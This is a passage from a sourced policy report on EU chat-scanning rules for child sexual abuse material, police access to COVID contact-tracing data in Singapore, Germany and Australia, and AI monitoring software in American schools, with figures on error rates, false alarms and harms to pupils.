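The 2021 regulation was due to end on 3 August 2024 because legislators expected to have a permanent law by then. No permanent law was ready, so they extended the regulation to 3 April 2026. According to Europeansources.info, the Commission proposed this extension on 30 November 2023, and the final version was published on 14 May 2024.

In December 2025 the Commission proposed extending the exception by two years. The member states' ambassadors agreed in January without substantial changes, according to Agence Europe's *EU Member States approve extension of derogation from ePrivacy directive*. The European Parliament also voted for an extension on 11 March 2026, by 458 votes to 103, but with limits. Telecompaper's *European Parliament wants encrypted comms excluded in new ePrivacy derogation proposal* reported that one of these limits barred scanning without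 judicial review. Agence Europe's *Interinstitutional negotiations on extending ePrivacy Directive derogation fail* (2026) reported that talks reached an impasse on 16 March. The exception lapsed on 3 April.

The proposal returned in July under a procedure that favored the Council, which adopted its own text on 2 July and sent it to Parliament for a second reading. At that stage, the Council's text becomes law unless an absolute majority of all members of Parliament votes to change or reject it. That majority was 360 votes, according to the European Parliament's *Combating child sexual abuse* (2026). On 9 July, Parliament reached the required majority to exclude end-to-end encrypted messages. It had by then dropped its demand for a court's involvement. The Council accepted the change and adopted the law on 23 July, according to Euronews' *EU temporarily extends controversial chat-scanning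 regime until 2028* (2026).

As of December 2026, companies may therefore scan unencrypted messages for grooming and for known and new images of child sexual abuse until 3 April 2028, under almost the same conditions as in 2021. The European Parliament and Council's *Temporary derogation from certain provisions of Directive 2002/58/EC* (2026) excludes messages to which end-to-end encryption "is, has been or will be applied". The words "will be" appear to rule out client-side scanning of the kind Apple once planned for photographs, because the phone would check a message before encrypting it.

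### What the Commission could and could not measure

The 2021 regulation required the Commission to consider whether scanning was proportionate, using error rates from the companies and conviction figures from the member states. The Commission's 2023 report covered 2021 and 2022. The European Commission's *Implementation of Regulation (EU) 2021/1232* (2025) covered the next two years, for which five companies sent in reports:

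| Company | Error rate, 2023 | Error rate, 2024 | What the company counted as an error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 1.14% (18 of 1,576) | 0.54% (10 of 1,834) | Hash matches that reviewers did not confirm |
| Meta | 0.32% (11,600 of 3.6 million) | 0.12% (1,800 of 1.5 million) | Items it restored after an appeal |
| Yubo, a social app | 20% | 13% | Flags on which moderators took no action |
| LinkedIn | 0% | 0% | Account restrictions it reversed on appeal |
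| Microsoft | no figure | no figure | Too little data to calculate a rate |

These numbers measure different things. Google's is close to a true false-positive rate, but only for photo matching. Meta's leaves out mistakes that users did not appeal and mistakes that Meta wrongly upheld on appeal. Meta reported that in 2022 it acted on 6.6 million items, users appealed 29,000 of them, and it restored 3,700. The restored items were 12.8% of those appealed and 0.06% of those acted on, and the smaller figure is at best a minimum error rate.

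Yubo's figures are the most relevant to the current dispute because they concern new images and grooming. Its moderators took no action on one flag in five in 2023 and about one in eight in 2024. One small company's figures are weak evidence, but they differ from Google's as one would expect when comparing a classifier with a list of known images.

The Commission also learned that the material is rare. LinkedIn processed more than 24 million images and videos from the EU in 2024 and found one abusive image. Microsoft identified 0.00027% of the items it scanned worldwide as CSAM, or about one in 370,000. At that rate, a classifier that wrongly flagged one harmless item in 1,000 would produce about 370 false flags for every abusive item it scanned.

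The governments' figures were worse. Poland counted 227 reports of online child sexual abuse over two years, while NCMEC had sent it 235,310 in 2022 alone. Hungary counted none under the regulation, compared with 109,434 from NCMEC. Germany said it could not provide statistics because it saw no legal basis for voluntary detection, and Malta, Portugal and Romania sent no data. Slovenia could not separate investigations that began with a company's report from others.

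That last problem matters most for convictions. A country may know how many people it convicted of these offenses, but it cannot tell what scanning contributed unless it also knows which cases began with a scan. Patrick Breyer, a former member of the European Parliament who campaigns against scanning, argues in *Chat control evaluation report* that the 2025 report failed to link scanning to convictions. He quotes it as finding that "available data are insufficient" to judge proportionality. These poor records leave the Commission unable to show that scanning everyone was justified. Breyer goes too far, though, in treating them as proof that scanning does not work, since it may still have led to children being rescued.

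### The permanent law and the dispute over whom to scan

On 11 May 2022 the Commission proposed a permanent regulation, which its opponents call Chat Control. The proposal centered on detection orders, which would work roughly like this:

1. A service assesses the risk that people will use it for child sexual abuse and takes steps to reduce it.
2. If a significant risk remains, a national authority may ask a court or an independent administrative body for an order.
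3. The order requires the service to scan for known images, new images or grooming, for a limited period.
4. The service sends what it finds to a new EU center, which removes obvious mistakes and passes the rest to the police.

An order could have covered every user of a service, including an encrypted one. To comply, an encrypted service would in practice have had to scan messages on users' phones or weaken its encryption.

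Parliament settled its position in November 2023. It wanted scanning orders to be a last resort, with a time limit and a judicial authority approving each one. The governments in the Council could not agree on their position until 26 November 2025, when they dropped compulsory scanning and kept voluntary scanning. *EU Council Approves New “Chat Control” Mandate* (Tsai, 2025) quotes Ken Macon, who objected that the Council's version would reward or penalize services according to whether they scanned, so scanning would be less voluntary than it seemed.

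*Trilog zur Chatkontrolle geht in entscheidende Phase* (Meister, 2026) described the central question in the talks that followed as whether services may voluntarily scan all users or must scan suspicious ones. Parliament worries more about privacy but favors compulsory scanning of suspects, which creates much less of a general surveillance capability. As with a wiretap, an authority names the suspects, and the service leaves everyone else's messages alone. Under voluntary scanning, the company examines everyone's messages without suspicion or a judge's order.

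The negotiators have provisionally agreed to exclude encrypted messages. The anoni.net community's *Encryption and the scope of voluntary scanning in the EU's Chat Control* (2026) summarizes a German diplomatic cable of 18 November on the scanning of other messages. At least nine governments want companies to be allowed to look for known images, new images and grooming. France and Hungary insist on including grooming. Parliament would allow searches only for known images, only of specific users, and only with prior approval.

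A sixth round of talks on 29 September brought no agreement on private chats (Rudl, *EU-Staaten und Parlament weiter uneins*, 2026). By late November, the Irish presidency of the Council was apparently considering bypassing Parliament's negotiators, though the presidency denied having contacted the leaders of the political groups (Rudl, *EU-Rat will für mehr Überwachung offenbar tricksen*, 2026). On 2 December, six days before the talks were supposed to end, important points were still open (Reuter, *Zivilgesellschaft warnt vor Ausweitung der Überwachung*, 2026). If the talks fail, the temporary exception continues until 2028.

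### The case for scanning and the case against it

Police and child-protection groups mainly argue that reports of child sexual abuse are lost when scanning stops. In March 2026, Catherine De Bolle, head of the EU police agency Europol, expressed grave concern about the permission's coming lapse, according to Agence Europe's *Europol fears a sharp slowdown in investigations into online child sexual abuse*.

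The gap in 2021 supports them. Between January and August of that year, the directive covered messaging services and no exception existed yet. NCMEC sent EU countries 555,834 reports in 2021 and 1,503,431 in 2022, and the Commission attributes the increase largely to the drop in voluntary detection during the gap. Worldwide, reports to NCMEC rose by only 9% between those years, so a general increase in abuse or reporting cannot explain much of the rise in the EU. Fewer reports do not translate directly into fewer rescued children, since NCMEC classed only 49% of its 2022 reports as containing enough information to start an investigation, but even half of the missing reports would be many leads.

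Child-protection groups also want scanning to go beyond known images. ECLAG's *Briefing note on the proposed Regulation combating child sexual abuse* (2025) cites a surge in grooming and sexual extortion, which photo matching cannot detect. NCMEC's grooming reports concerning the EU rose from 7,691 in 2022 to 106,069 in 2024. Some of that increase is probably due to a 2024 American law that required companies to report the enticement of minors, but the problem is clearly not small.

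Opponents object most to scanning people who are not under suspicion. In a joint opinion of July 2022, the European Data Protection Board, made up of the national regulators, and the European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees the EU's own institutions, warned that the proposed permanent law could lead to general and indiscriminate scanning of almost all electronic communication. They wanted grooming detection removed from the proposal. *EU Governments to Greenlight Chat Control 2.0 Mass Scanning mandate* (Breyer, 2026) reports that in December 2026 nearly 600 security and privacy scientists signed an open letter against indiscriminate scanning.

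The European Court of Human Rights, which is not an EU body, ruled on encryption in *Podchasov v. Russia* (2024). Russian law required messaging services to store their users' messages for six months and give the security service the means to decrypt them. In 2017 the security service ordered Telegram to help it read the chats of six terrorism suspects, and Telegram replied that it could not do this for encrypted chats without weakening encryption for everybody. The court unanimously found a violation of the right to private life. It held that requiring services to decrypt end-to-end encrypted messages was disproportionate because it risked forcing them to weaken protection for all users.

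*Podchasov* is a strong argument against detection orders for encrypted services, and it is consistent with the exclusion that negotiators have since provisionally agreed. It matters much less for the temporary exception, under which no government orders a search and companies scan only messages they can already read. The exception faces a harder legal problem in its own preamble, where Recital 8 acknowledges that voluntary scanning interferes with the rights of all users and singles out measures that "permanently involve a general and indiscriminate monitoring" of their messages. Each renewal makes the exception harder to defend because it becomes less temporary.

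### Whether the end date forced a review

A sunset clause is supposed to make supporters of a measure justify it again with fresh evidence, but the 2024 extension was almost automatic. The Commission's evaluation was due by 3 August 2023 but appeared on 19 December, nineteen days after the Commission had proposed the extension. The Council settled its position the next day, so the governments can hardly have weighed the findings. The process produced one useful change, a standard form for the companies' figures. The companies did not use it for the 2025 report, arguing that it had arrived too late in the reporting period.

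Because the exception had an end date, Parliament could refuse in 2026 to renew it on the Commission's terms. In one of the March votes, Parliament rejected the automated assessment of unknown material by a single vote, according to a passage from Breyer that Tsai reproduces. The exception then lapsed for nearly four months, and when it returned, it did not cover encrypted messages.

The concession also gave up fairly little. Companies' servers cannot read end-to-end encrypted messages, so excluding them mainly prevents a future move to scanning on phones. Companies may still scan everyone's unencrypted messages without a judge's approval. The EU renewed the measure despite the missing figures on errors and convictions, so the end date led to a negotiation but not much of a review. The measure was meant to last three years, but by April 2028 it will have been available for more than six.

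The next evaluation is also due too late. The Commission must deliver it within 18 months of the new law's entry into force, so by early 2028, a couple of months before the exception ends. The 2024 extension took five and a half months from proposal to publication. If another renewal took as long, the Commission would again have to propose it before its own evaluation was due. Legislators could avoid this by making the evaluation due a year before the exception ends, and by withdrawing the exception from any company that does not supply a usable error rate.

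## Contact-tracing data and the police in Singapore, Germany and Australia

The EU's scanning law lists the only things a company may do with flagged data. Such a limit matters most when the police want the data for something else, as they did with several contact-tracing systems during the COVID-19 pandemic. None of these systems used AI, but the comparison is useful because three countries gathered much the same information, about who had been near whom, and set different limits on its reuse. Singapore at first relied on a minister's promise, Germany banned other uses by statute, and Australia made them a crime.

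### Singapore's promise

Singapore's government launched TraceTogether in March 2020. The app used Bluetooth, a short-range radio signal, to record which other users had been nearby, but not where they had met. It worked roughly like this:

1. The user registered with a phone number and, from June 2020, a national identity number. The government kept these on its server.
2. When two users met, their phones exchanged coded messages. Each phone stored them in encrypted form and deleted them after 25 days.
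3. If a user caught COVID-19, the health ministry sent a PIN that let the user upload the stored records.
4. Contact tracers at the ministry decoded the records and called the people at risk.

A small Bluetooth token later did the same job for people without a smartphone.

On 5 June 2020 Vivian Balakrishnan, the minister in charge, told Parliament that "this data is only used for contact tracing" (*TraceTogether Programme*, 2020). That was already untrue. Section 20 of Singapore's Criminal Procedure Code lets the police order anyone to produce data for a criminal investigation, and no law exempted TraceTogether. Mothership (2021), a Singapore news site, reported that the police had used this power in May 2020 to ask for TraceTogether data after someone stabbed a jogger to death. They learned nothing useful, because the suspect had not installed the app.

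In late October 2020 a member of the public asked Balakrishnan whether the police could use the data in a murder case. His staff checked and told him that the police could, and had already asked for it once. Ministers then discussed whether to exempt the data, according to Mothership's account of his later explanation. In early December Christopher de Souza, a member of Parliament, filed a question on the same point. The government confirmed the police's power on 4 January 2021, in Tan's *Oral Reply to Parliamentary Question on Whether TraceTogether Data will be Used* (2021).

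The public therefore found out about two months after the minister did. In October the government had announced that people would need TraceTogether to enter shops, restaurants and other public places, and uptake passed 70% in December. Many people joined before the promise was corrected. Balakrishnan's excuse, in *Clarification on the Usage of TraceTogether Data* (2021), was that he had not thought of the Criminal Procedure Code when he made the promise.

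### The law that replaced the promise

Parliament passed an urgent law in February 2021. The Parliament of Singapore's *COVID-19 (Temporary Measures) (Amendment) Bill* (2021) told public agencies to use the data only for contact tracing, and let the police demand it only for seven kinds of serious offense:

- illegal use or possession of explosives, firearms, corrosive substances or dangerous weapons
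- terrorism
- causing or concealing a death, or deliberately causing a life-threatening injury
- drug offenses that carry the death penalty
- escape from custody, if the person is likely to cause imminent harm
- kidnapping and hostage-taking
- rape and other serious sexual assault

The law overrode section 20 and anything else that would have allowed wider disclosure. People could refuse an unlawful order, and an official who misused the data faced up to two years in prison, a fine of up to S$20,000, or both. Only Parliament could add offenses to the list. The law also covered SafeEntry, a separate system that recorded people's visits to shops and other venues.

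Some members of Parliament wanted the list to include more crimes straight away, such as molestation and offenses against vulnerable people. In his closing speech, *COVID-19 (Temporary Measures) (Amendment) Bill* (2021), junior home affairs minister Desmond Tan agreed that the data would help to solve these crimes but refused to add them. He also admitted that if a court tried a serious and a lesser offense together, nobody could realistically separate the data used for each.

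The police made no further requests up to April 2022, according to Shanmugam's *Written Reply to Parliamentary Question on Use of TraceTogether Data* (2022). The government shut the system down in early 2024 and deleted everything except the records from the 2020 murder case, which the police had found useless. The police will keep those records indefinitely because the conviction or sentence could be challenged many years later, according to the Ministry of Digital Development and Information's *Discontinuation of TraceTogether and SafeEntry* (2024). This is a reasonable justification, but in 2021 Balakrishnan had told Parliament that the authorities would delete data from investigations once court proceedings ended.

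### Germany's ban and the Mainz case

Luca was a private German app that replaced the paper lists on which restaurants and bars had to collect their guests' contact details. A guest scanned a QR code on arrival, and Luca recorded their name, address, telephone number and length of stay. The Science Media Center's *Luca-App* points out that restaurants could not read these records, unlike the paper lists. The company behind Luca could not read them either. According to DW's *German police under fire for misuse of COVID app* (2022), decrypting them required the consent of both the local health office and the venue.

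Police had already taken an interest in the paper guest lists, and Niedernhuber (2020), in *Die Verwendung von Corona-Gästelisten zur Strafverfolgung*, argued that even a Sunday lunch at a favorite Italian restaurant deserved protection. Section 28a(4) of Germany's Infection Protection Act then limited the use of such contact data to contact tracing, with no exception for serious crime.

On 29 November 2021, a man suffered a fatal head injury outside a restaurant in Mainz. To find witnesses, police and prosecutors asked the health office for the restaurant's Luca records. At their request, the health office reportedly simulated an infection at the restaurant (Murphy, 2022, *Germany's Covid tracing app data used illegally by police*). It then passed on the details of 21 people, whom the police contacted and questioned. Luca's encryption prevented the company and hackers from reading the records,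 but the health office was entitled to open them and did so on false grounds.

Press reports exposed the case in January 2022. The state's data protection commissioner, Dieter Kugelmann, opened proceedings against the authorities, which by then had admitted acting unlawfully. Kugelmann said the prosecutors and the health office had either not known the law or ignored it, according to the LfDI Rheinland-Pfalz's *Nach Erhebung und Nutzung von Kontaktdaten aus der LUCA-App durch die Staatsanwaltschaft* (2022). The prosecutors apologized to the people affected and promised not to use the data further, The Local reported.

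DW knew of no other case in which the police had obtained Luca data, but the company told DW that it often received requests from the police and routinely refused them. According to a question in Berlin's parliament, reproduced in the Senatsverwaltung für Inneres, Digitalisierung und Sport's *Datenabfragen durch Sicherheitsbehörden bei Luca-App-Betreibern und Gesundheitsämtern* (2022), police in Baden-Württemberg had also approached health offices. The Bavarian authorities had expressly briefed the police on the ban and knew of no Luca cases, according to the Bayerischer Landtag. A briefing takes little effort, and it might have prevented the Mainz case if the officials there really did not know the law.

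Luca sometimes did little for public health. In Rostock, the health office had used Luca data for five of about 4,800 infections, according to a reply published by FragDenStaat (2021). Figures from one city don't show how useful the app was overall, but collecting the names of everyone who eats out is harder to justify if the health office rarely uses them.

### Australia's criminal penalties

Australia launched COVIDSafe on 27 April 2020. According to *Contact Tracing Apps*, the app's design drew heavily on software that TraceTogether's makers had published. Phones stored encounters between users, and a user who tested positive could upload theirs to a national data store.

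Australia's Parliament gave COVIDSafe data much stronger legal protection in May 2020, within weeks of the app's launch. The bill created offenses covering the collection, use, disclosure and deletion of the data (Parliament of Australia, 2020). The police could not obtain the data even for a murder investigation, and misuse carried up to five years in prison. The law also required the government to delete the data once the health minister declared the app was no longer needed.

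The Inspector-General of Intelligence and Security, who oversees Australia's intelligence agencies, checked whether they obeyed the law on COVIDSafe data. The first report, in November 2020, found that agencies had collected some of this data incidentally, for example while executing warrants, according to iTnews' *COVIDSafe data 'incidentally' collected by intelligence agencies in first six months*. The law allowed this because agents who lawfully copy a phone cannot always leave out one app. The Inspector-General found no evidence that anyone had decrypted, accessed or used the data. *COVIDSafe Report November 2021–May 2022*, from the office of Australia's privacy commissioner (OAIC), records the same conclusion for the six months it covers.

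The commissioner's own criticisms were milder. The main one in the OAIC's *COVIDSafe Report May–November 2021* was that people who asked the government to delete their registration details did not get a proper notice about what it would do with the information in their request. The health department accepted the recommendations.

The law's weakness was that it protected only COVIDSafe. Australian states ran their own QR-code check-in systems, and state police obtained those records several times, according to *Exploring the Drivers and Barriers to Uptake for Digital Contact Tracing* (2021). Western Australia and the Canberra government responded with laws for their own apps. ACT Hansard (2021) describes the Canberra bill, under which courts could admit check-in data only in cases about disobeying contact-tracing directions. Singapore had avoided this gap by covering both SafeEntry and TraceTogether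 in the same law.

### The Apple-Google design

Apple and Google offered governments a system that never gave the authorities a list of contacts:

1. Each phone broadcasts a random code, which changes every 10 to 15 minutes, and remembers the codes it receives from phones nearby.
2. A user who tests positive can upload the keys to their own recent codes. The phone does not upload the codes it has received.
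3. Every other phone downloads these keys and checks whether it has met any of the codes. If it has, it warns its owner.

TraceTogether also kept contacts on the phone until someone fell ill, but this was not enough to protect users, because the government's server held the information needed to turn the app's coded messages into names. Once a user left the program and the government deleted the registration, nobody could decrypt that user's messages on other people's phones, according to Balakrishnan's *TraceTogether Programme Data Deregistration* (2021). The Apple-Google system had no such central register. It also did not record locations, so the police could not have used it to find a restaurant's guests, as 9to5Mac (2022) noted after the Mainz case.

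But the system gave human contact tracers less information. Singapore rejected it in June 2020 because its tracers wanted to know how, when, where and from whom a patient had caught the virus, Balakrishnan explained in the Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Minister for Foreign Affairs Dr Vivian Balakrishnan's Skype Interview* (2020). They needed chains of transmission to find carriers without symptoms. This was a serious reason, as the Ministry of Digital Development and Information's *Amendments In Covid-19 (Temporary Measures) Act* (2021) credits TraceTogether and other digital tools with cutting average contact-tracing time from four days to less than a day and a half.

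### How well the limits held

| System | Who could learn the names | Limit on other uses | Known use by police or intelligence agencies |
|---|---|---|---|
| TraceTogether until February 2021 | Health ministry | A minister's promise | One lawful request, with no useful result |
| TraceTogether from February 2021 | Health ministry | Statute with an exception for serious offenses; up to two years in prison | None up to April 2022 |
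| Luca | Health office, with the venue's consent | Statutory ban without exceptions | Unlawful use of 21 people's data in Mainz |
| COVIDSafe | Health officials | Statutory ban; up to five years in prison | Incidental collection, with no evidence of use |
| Apple-Google system | Nobody, from the system alone | No central list of contacts | No list to request |

The promise failed because the police had a legal power to obtain the data, and a minister's incorrect description of the system could not suspend that power. Singapore's police asked for the data once in the eleven months before the later law and not at all in the fourteen months after it, a difference too small to show how much the law achieved.

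A statute clearly mattered once someone discovered a misuse. The request in Singapore's murder case was lawful regardless of what the minister had said, so the police had no breach to admit. In Mainz, the authorities had to admit a breach and stop using the data. But the German ban did not stop officials from asking for the data or handing it over, and the public learned of the breach from the press rather than from any routine check.

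Australia's clean record also does not show that the threat of prison works. Regular inspections may have mattered as much, and the Inspector-General examined intelligence agencies, not the state police forces that had used check-in records.

The best argument for giving the police some access is that someone could die because of a total ban. Balakrishnan asked Parliament who would refuse the parents of a kidnapped child if they found the child's token and begged the police to unlock it. Australia accepted that risk in its law to protect confidence in the app. Singapore's one request produced nothing useful, so the actual cases give Balakrishnan's argument little support, but one case is too few to show that such data would never help.

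### Effects on trust and use

Few people left Singapore's TraceTogether programme after the disclosure. Mothership reported that in the following month, 350 people asked the government to delete their data, while more than 390,000 joined. By the end of April 2021, about 4.9 million people, or 92% of residents over the age of six, had enrolled, and only 1,155 had asked to leave. About 5,900 people left between January 2021 and April 2022, according to Teo's *Requests to deregister from TraceTogether programme* (2022).

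Balakrishnan took the growth in users as a sign of trust, but people increasingly needed TraceTogether for everyday activities. Anyone who distrusted it could also switch off Bluetooth and stay enrolled, and these figures would still include them.

*Public Perception of the Use of Digital Contact-Tracing Tools* (Huang, Tay and colleagues, 2022) reports interviews with 4,097 patients and visitors at a Singapore hospital between July 2020 and February 2021. The researchers asked people to list their concerns and used software to score how negative the words were. Responses were most negative in January 2021, when the news about the police broke, although uptake kept rising. The survey cannot establish that the news changed anyone's mind, because the researchers interviewed different people each month and people at one hospital may not represent the country.

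Some politicians in Germany told people to delete Luca, but that doesn't show whether users did. *The acceptability and uptake of smartphone tracking for COVID-19 in Australia* found that participants rated the Apple-Google design as less private, secure and trustworthy than a comparable government app, even though the Apple-Google design gave the authorities no list of contacts.

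## Software that watches pupils' accounts in American schools

Pupils in American public schools often cannot opt out of the software that reads what they write on school accounts, unlike residents of Singapore, who could leave TraceTogether, though daily life was harder without it. Bryan and Lurye's *‘Why does my boyfriend hit me?’* (2025), a joint investigation by the Seattle Times and the Associated Press (AP), describes Tim Reiland, a father in Owasso, Oklahoma, who went years without knowing that his children's district used such software. He found out when he asked whether his daughter could bring her own laptop to school, and the district refused.

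Demand for these products grew during the pandemic, when nearly every child received a school laptop or tablet. By 2025 about 1,500 districts used Gaggle, one of the best-known products, to watch some 6 million pupils. The Center for Democracy & Technology, a digital rights group in Washington, surveyed teachers and parents in the summer of 2025 for *Hand in Hand*. 89% of teachers said their school monitored pupils' online activity. Only half of parents said so, and another quarter did not know.

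### How the products work

American schools have long run web filters, which block pornography and other material, because a federal law requires them. Monitoring software goes further. It records what a pupil did, links it to the pupil's name and tells the staff. Gaggle works roughly like this:

1. The school gives the company access to its pupils' Google or Microsoft accounts, including email and documents.
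2. An algorithm scans what pupils write or search for, 24 hours a day. It covers school laptops, and also a pupil's own computer while the pupil is logged in to a school account.
3. When the algorithm finds a possible sign of self-harm, bullying or violence, it sends a screenshot to a reviewer at Gaggle.
4. If the reviewer thinks the matter may be serious, the company alerts the school, and it telephones if the danger seems imminent. In rare cases, when nobody at the school answers, Gaggle may ask the police to check on the pupil.
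5. The school decides whether to talk to the pupil, the parents or the police. A counselor in Vancouver, Washington, told the reporters that the district contacted parents immediately in about half of cases.

O'Daffer, Liu and Bloss (2025), in *School-Based Online Surveillance of Youth*, compared 14 such companies by what their websites offered in the first half of 2024. Twelve watched pupils around the clock wherever they were. Ten used AI to flag activity, but only six listed people who check the flags. Three of the best-known products differed in what they covered:

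| Product | Source of the data | Pupils' own devices | Pupils' personal accounts | Human reviewers | Risk score for each pupil |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaggle | School accounts | Some activity | No | None listed | No |
| GoGuardian | School accounts and software on school devices | No | No | Yes | No |
| Securly | School accounts and public posts | Some activity | Some activity | None listed | Yes |

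Websites are marketing material, and the entry for Gaggle's reviewers is probably wrong, because the AP and a district that bought the product both describe them. The last column matters most for surveillance because a "wellness" or "risk" score, which four of the 14 companies offered, is a standing profile of a child, whereas an alert concerns one message.

Monitoring outside school hours also changes who gets the alerts. *Off Task* (Laird, Dwyer and Grant-Chapman, 2023), an earlier survey by the Center for Democracy & Technology, found that 38% of teachers worked at schools that did this. Of those teachers, 39% said the police received alerts during those hours. A worrying message sent on a Saturday night may therefore reach a police officer before it reaches anyone who knows the pupil.

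### From blocking pornography to enforcing rules

GoGuardian's first products kept pupils away from pornography. Then a pupil at a school that was testing the software died by suicide, and an administrator asked whether better monitoring could have prevented it. The company built a system to look for signs of self-harm, according to Axios' *Schools turn to AI to monitor students' mental health* (2018). The system matched keywords at first, which produced thousands of unnecessary alerts, so GoGuardian added AI.

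Schools then used monitoring for discipline as well. In the Center for Democracy & Technology's *Hidden Harms* (2022), 70% of teachers at monitored schools said that one purpose was to find out whether pupils had broken disciplinary rules, while 47% named mental health crises and 45% named threats to others. Of these teachers, 78% knew of pupils whom the software had flagged for discipline, and 54% knew of pupils referred to a counselor or similar adult because of it. Discipline had less support from parents and pupils, who supported monitoring most strongly when it was meant to prevent harm.

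Some districts openly stated both purposes. Lawrence Public Schools, in Kansas, told families that Gaggle supported safety and well-being and helped ensure that pupils followed the student code of conduct. Such a broad purpose excludes few uses of the software. Kristin Woelfel, a lawyer at the Center for Democracy & Technology, told The Pitch in *Some Missouri schools use AI, digital tools to prevent suicides* that a school can customize these tools, and that somebody only has to decide to look for a certain category of pupil or content.

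For *Beyond the Screen*, Thakur, Grant-Chapman and Laird (2023) interviewed 20 parents whose children had faced consequences from monitoring. Ten cases involved "inappropriate" content, often a banned site such as YouTube, six involved bullying, and only two involved a risk of self-harm. One boy got into trouble over research for an essay on the Defense of Marriage Act, a former federal law against recognizing same-sex marriage. The researchers chose parents with such experiences, so the interviews cannot show how common these cases are.

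### False alarms in Lawrence and exposed files in Vancouver

Companies do not disclose their error rates, so outsiders can usually learn them only if a school keeps its own records, as the Lawrence district did. Lurye (2025) obtained the district's data through a public records request for an AP investigation, *Schools are using AI to spy on students*. Gaggle had alerted the district to more than 1,200 incidents in ten months, and school officials judged almost two-thirds of them to be non-issues. More than 200 of those false alarms came from homework. Gaggle flagged one pupil for editing a friend's college essay that contained the words "mental health". It also deleted photographs from the accounts of a photography class because it had detected nudity, and the pupils had to use their own backups to show that there was none.

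One useful alert in three is far better than the one in 112 in the opening example of a search for attack plotters, partly because distress is much more common among teenagers than plotting is among adults. But if Gaggle's reviewers worked as the company describes, these alerts had already passed human review. The records also cannot show how many pupils in danger the software missed. Lawrence later adjusted its settings to reduce false alerts.

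In Vancouver, Washington, monitoring software issued alerts about nearly 2,200 pupils, about a tenth of the district, between October 2023 and October 2024. At the district's arts school, it flagged about one in four pupils. One pupil there had to see the principal over a short story with a mildly violent scene.

The Vancouver case also showed that storing flagged material puts pupils' privacy at risk. Gaggle saved a screenshot of whatever set off each alert. When reporters asked the district what kind of content the software flagged, officials sent them links to almost 3,500 files, not realizing that the links needed no password. The files included pupils' names and their writing about depression, addiction, eating disorders and suicide.

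Gaggle has since changed the system so that a link stops working after 72 hours for anyone without an account. It keeps the links open until then because staff often receive alerts on their phones at night and have to act quickly. That is a fair reason to make access quick, but anyone who gets a link within those 72 hours can still read a child's private writing.

### Arrests and involuntary psychiatric examinations

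In August 2023 a 13-year-old girl in Tennessee was chatting with classmates through her school email account. They had teased her about her tan and called her Mexican. When a friend asked about her plans for Thursday, she answered with a joke about killing Mexicans. The monitoring software Gaggle flagged it, and the police arrested her the same morning. According to her parents' lawsuit, officers interrogated and strip-searched her and did not let her parents speak to her until the next day. A court placed her under house arrest for eight weeks, required a psychological evaluation and sent her to an alternative school for 20 days.

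Jeff Patterson, Gaggle's chief executive, told the AP that the school had not used the product as intended and that he wished it had treated the message as "a teachable moment". But Tennessee had passed a law that year requiring schools to report any threat of mass violence against a school to the police immediately. Such a law makes it risky for a principal to dismiss a doubtful message as a joke. It also widens the monitoring system without any change to the software, because the police now receive alerts that a school might have handled itself.

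In Polk County, Florida, the school safety program received nearly 500 Gaggle alerts over four years, which led to 72 involuntary hospitalizations, or about one for every seven alerts. Florida's Baker Act lets the authorities order a psychiatric examination of someone who may be a danger to themselves or others. Some of those examinations may have saved a child's life, but the figures do not show how many. Sam Boyd, a lawyer at the Southern Poverty Law Center, a civil rights group, told the AP that many children remember such an examination as traumatic.

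None of these investigations or surveys includes a national count of arrests after alerts. In 2022, 44% of teachers at monitored schools said that monitoring had led to police contact with pupils, and in 2023, 38% said they knew a pupil who had been contacted by police because of monitoring. The 2025 survey found no increase since the 2023–24 school year. These percentages don't measure the share of pupils affected, because dozens of teachers may know about the same arrest. They do suggest that monitoring regularly leads to police contact.

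### Effects on LGBTQ pupils and other groups

Monitoring can reveal a pupil's sexual orientation or gender identity to adults whom the pupil has not told. At least six pupils in the Vancouver files had potentially been outed to school staff. In Durham, North Carolina, an advocate told the school board that an alert about self-harm had outed a pupil to an unsupportive family. Most staff there had found Gaggle helpful in a trial, but the board voted in 2023 to stop using it.

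The surveys suggest this happens elsewhere too. In both 2022 and 2023, 29% of LGBTQ pupils at monitored schools said that monitoring had outed them or someone they knew. Among all pupils, the figure rose from 13% to 19%. LGBTQ pupils were also more likely than others to report that they or another pupil had been in trouble (56% against 44% in 2022) or in contact with the police or another adult over a suspected crime (31% against 19%).

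LGBTQ pupils probably know more LGBTQ classmates, which would explain part of the gap in outing but less of the gap in discipline. In 2022, 55% of Hispanic and 48% of Black pupils said that they or someone they knew had got into trouble because of monitoring, compared with 41% of white pupils, according to Global EdTech's *Monitoring software harmful for students*. The surveys cannot separate the software's errors from differences in how schools respond to the same alert.

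Poorer pupils are also likely to be watched more, because pupils who have only a school device cannot use a private laptop and account to keep personal matters off the school's system. Laird and colleagues found that 18% of teachers at schools with many low-income pupils knew a pupil whom monitoring had outed, compared with 4% at other schools.

### Whether monitoring saves lives

School officials can point to successes. Lawrence said that its software had detected dozens of imminent threats of suicide or violence. In a district near Seattle, a pupil who may have been a victim of trafficking deliberately wrote messages on a monitored account, knowing that a staff member would read them. Researchers from RAND, an American research organization, wrote in Time that a superintendent had told them the software can find at-risk pupils whom the staff had not noticed. Patterson adds that a school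 may be held liable if a pupil makes a threat on its computers and nobody acts.

Gaggle reported more than 235,000 alerts about self-harm and violence in the 2020–21 school year, according to District Administration. That count doesn't measure how many lives were saved, and most of the alerts in Lawrence turned out to be non-issues.

There is little independent evidence on how well this software works. RAND's *Artificial Intelligence-Based Student Activity Monitoring for Suicide Risk* (2024), a preliminary study of how schools used these programs and what people thought of them, found only "scant evidence" of either benefits or risks, as quoted by Bryan and Lurye. Benjamin Boudreaux, who co-wrote it, told them that more alerts would not prevent suicides at a school without enough counselors. Vancouver paid $328,036 for three years of Gaggle, about the cost of one extra counselor, so the software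 is best compared with what else the money could buy.

Owasso shows why detection alone may not be enough. Its schools received nearly 1,000 alerts in 2023–24, including 168 for harassment. That school year Nex Benedict, a nonbinary pupil, died by suicide after relentless bullying. Federal investigators later found that the district had responded to some families' reports of sexual harassment with "deliberate indifference".

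A proper test would assign districts at random to start monitoring now or in a few years, and compare deaths and hospital visits, counted by someone other than the vendor. Let *a* be the yearly rate of the harm without monitoring and *b* the rate with it. For an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level, each group needs about

7.85(*a* + *b*) / (*a* − *b*)²

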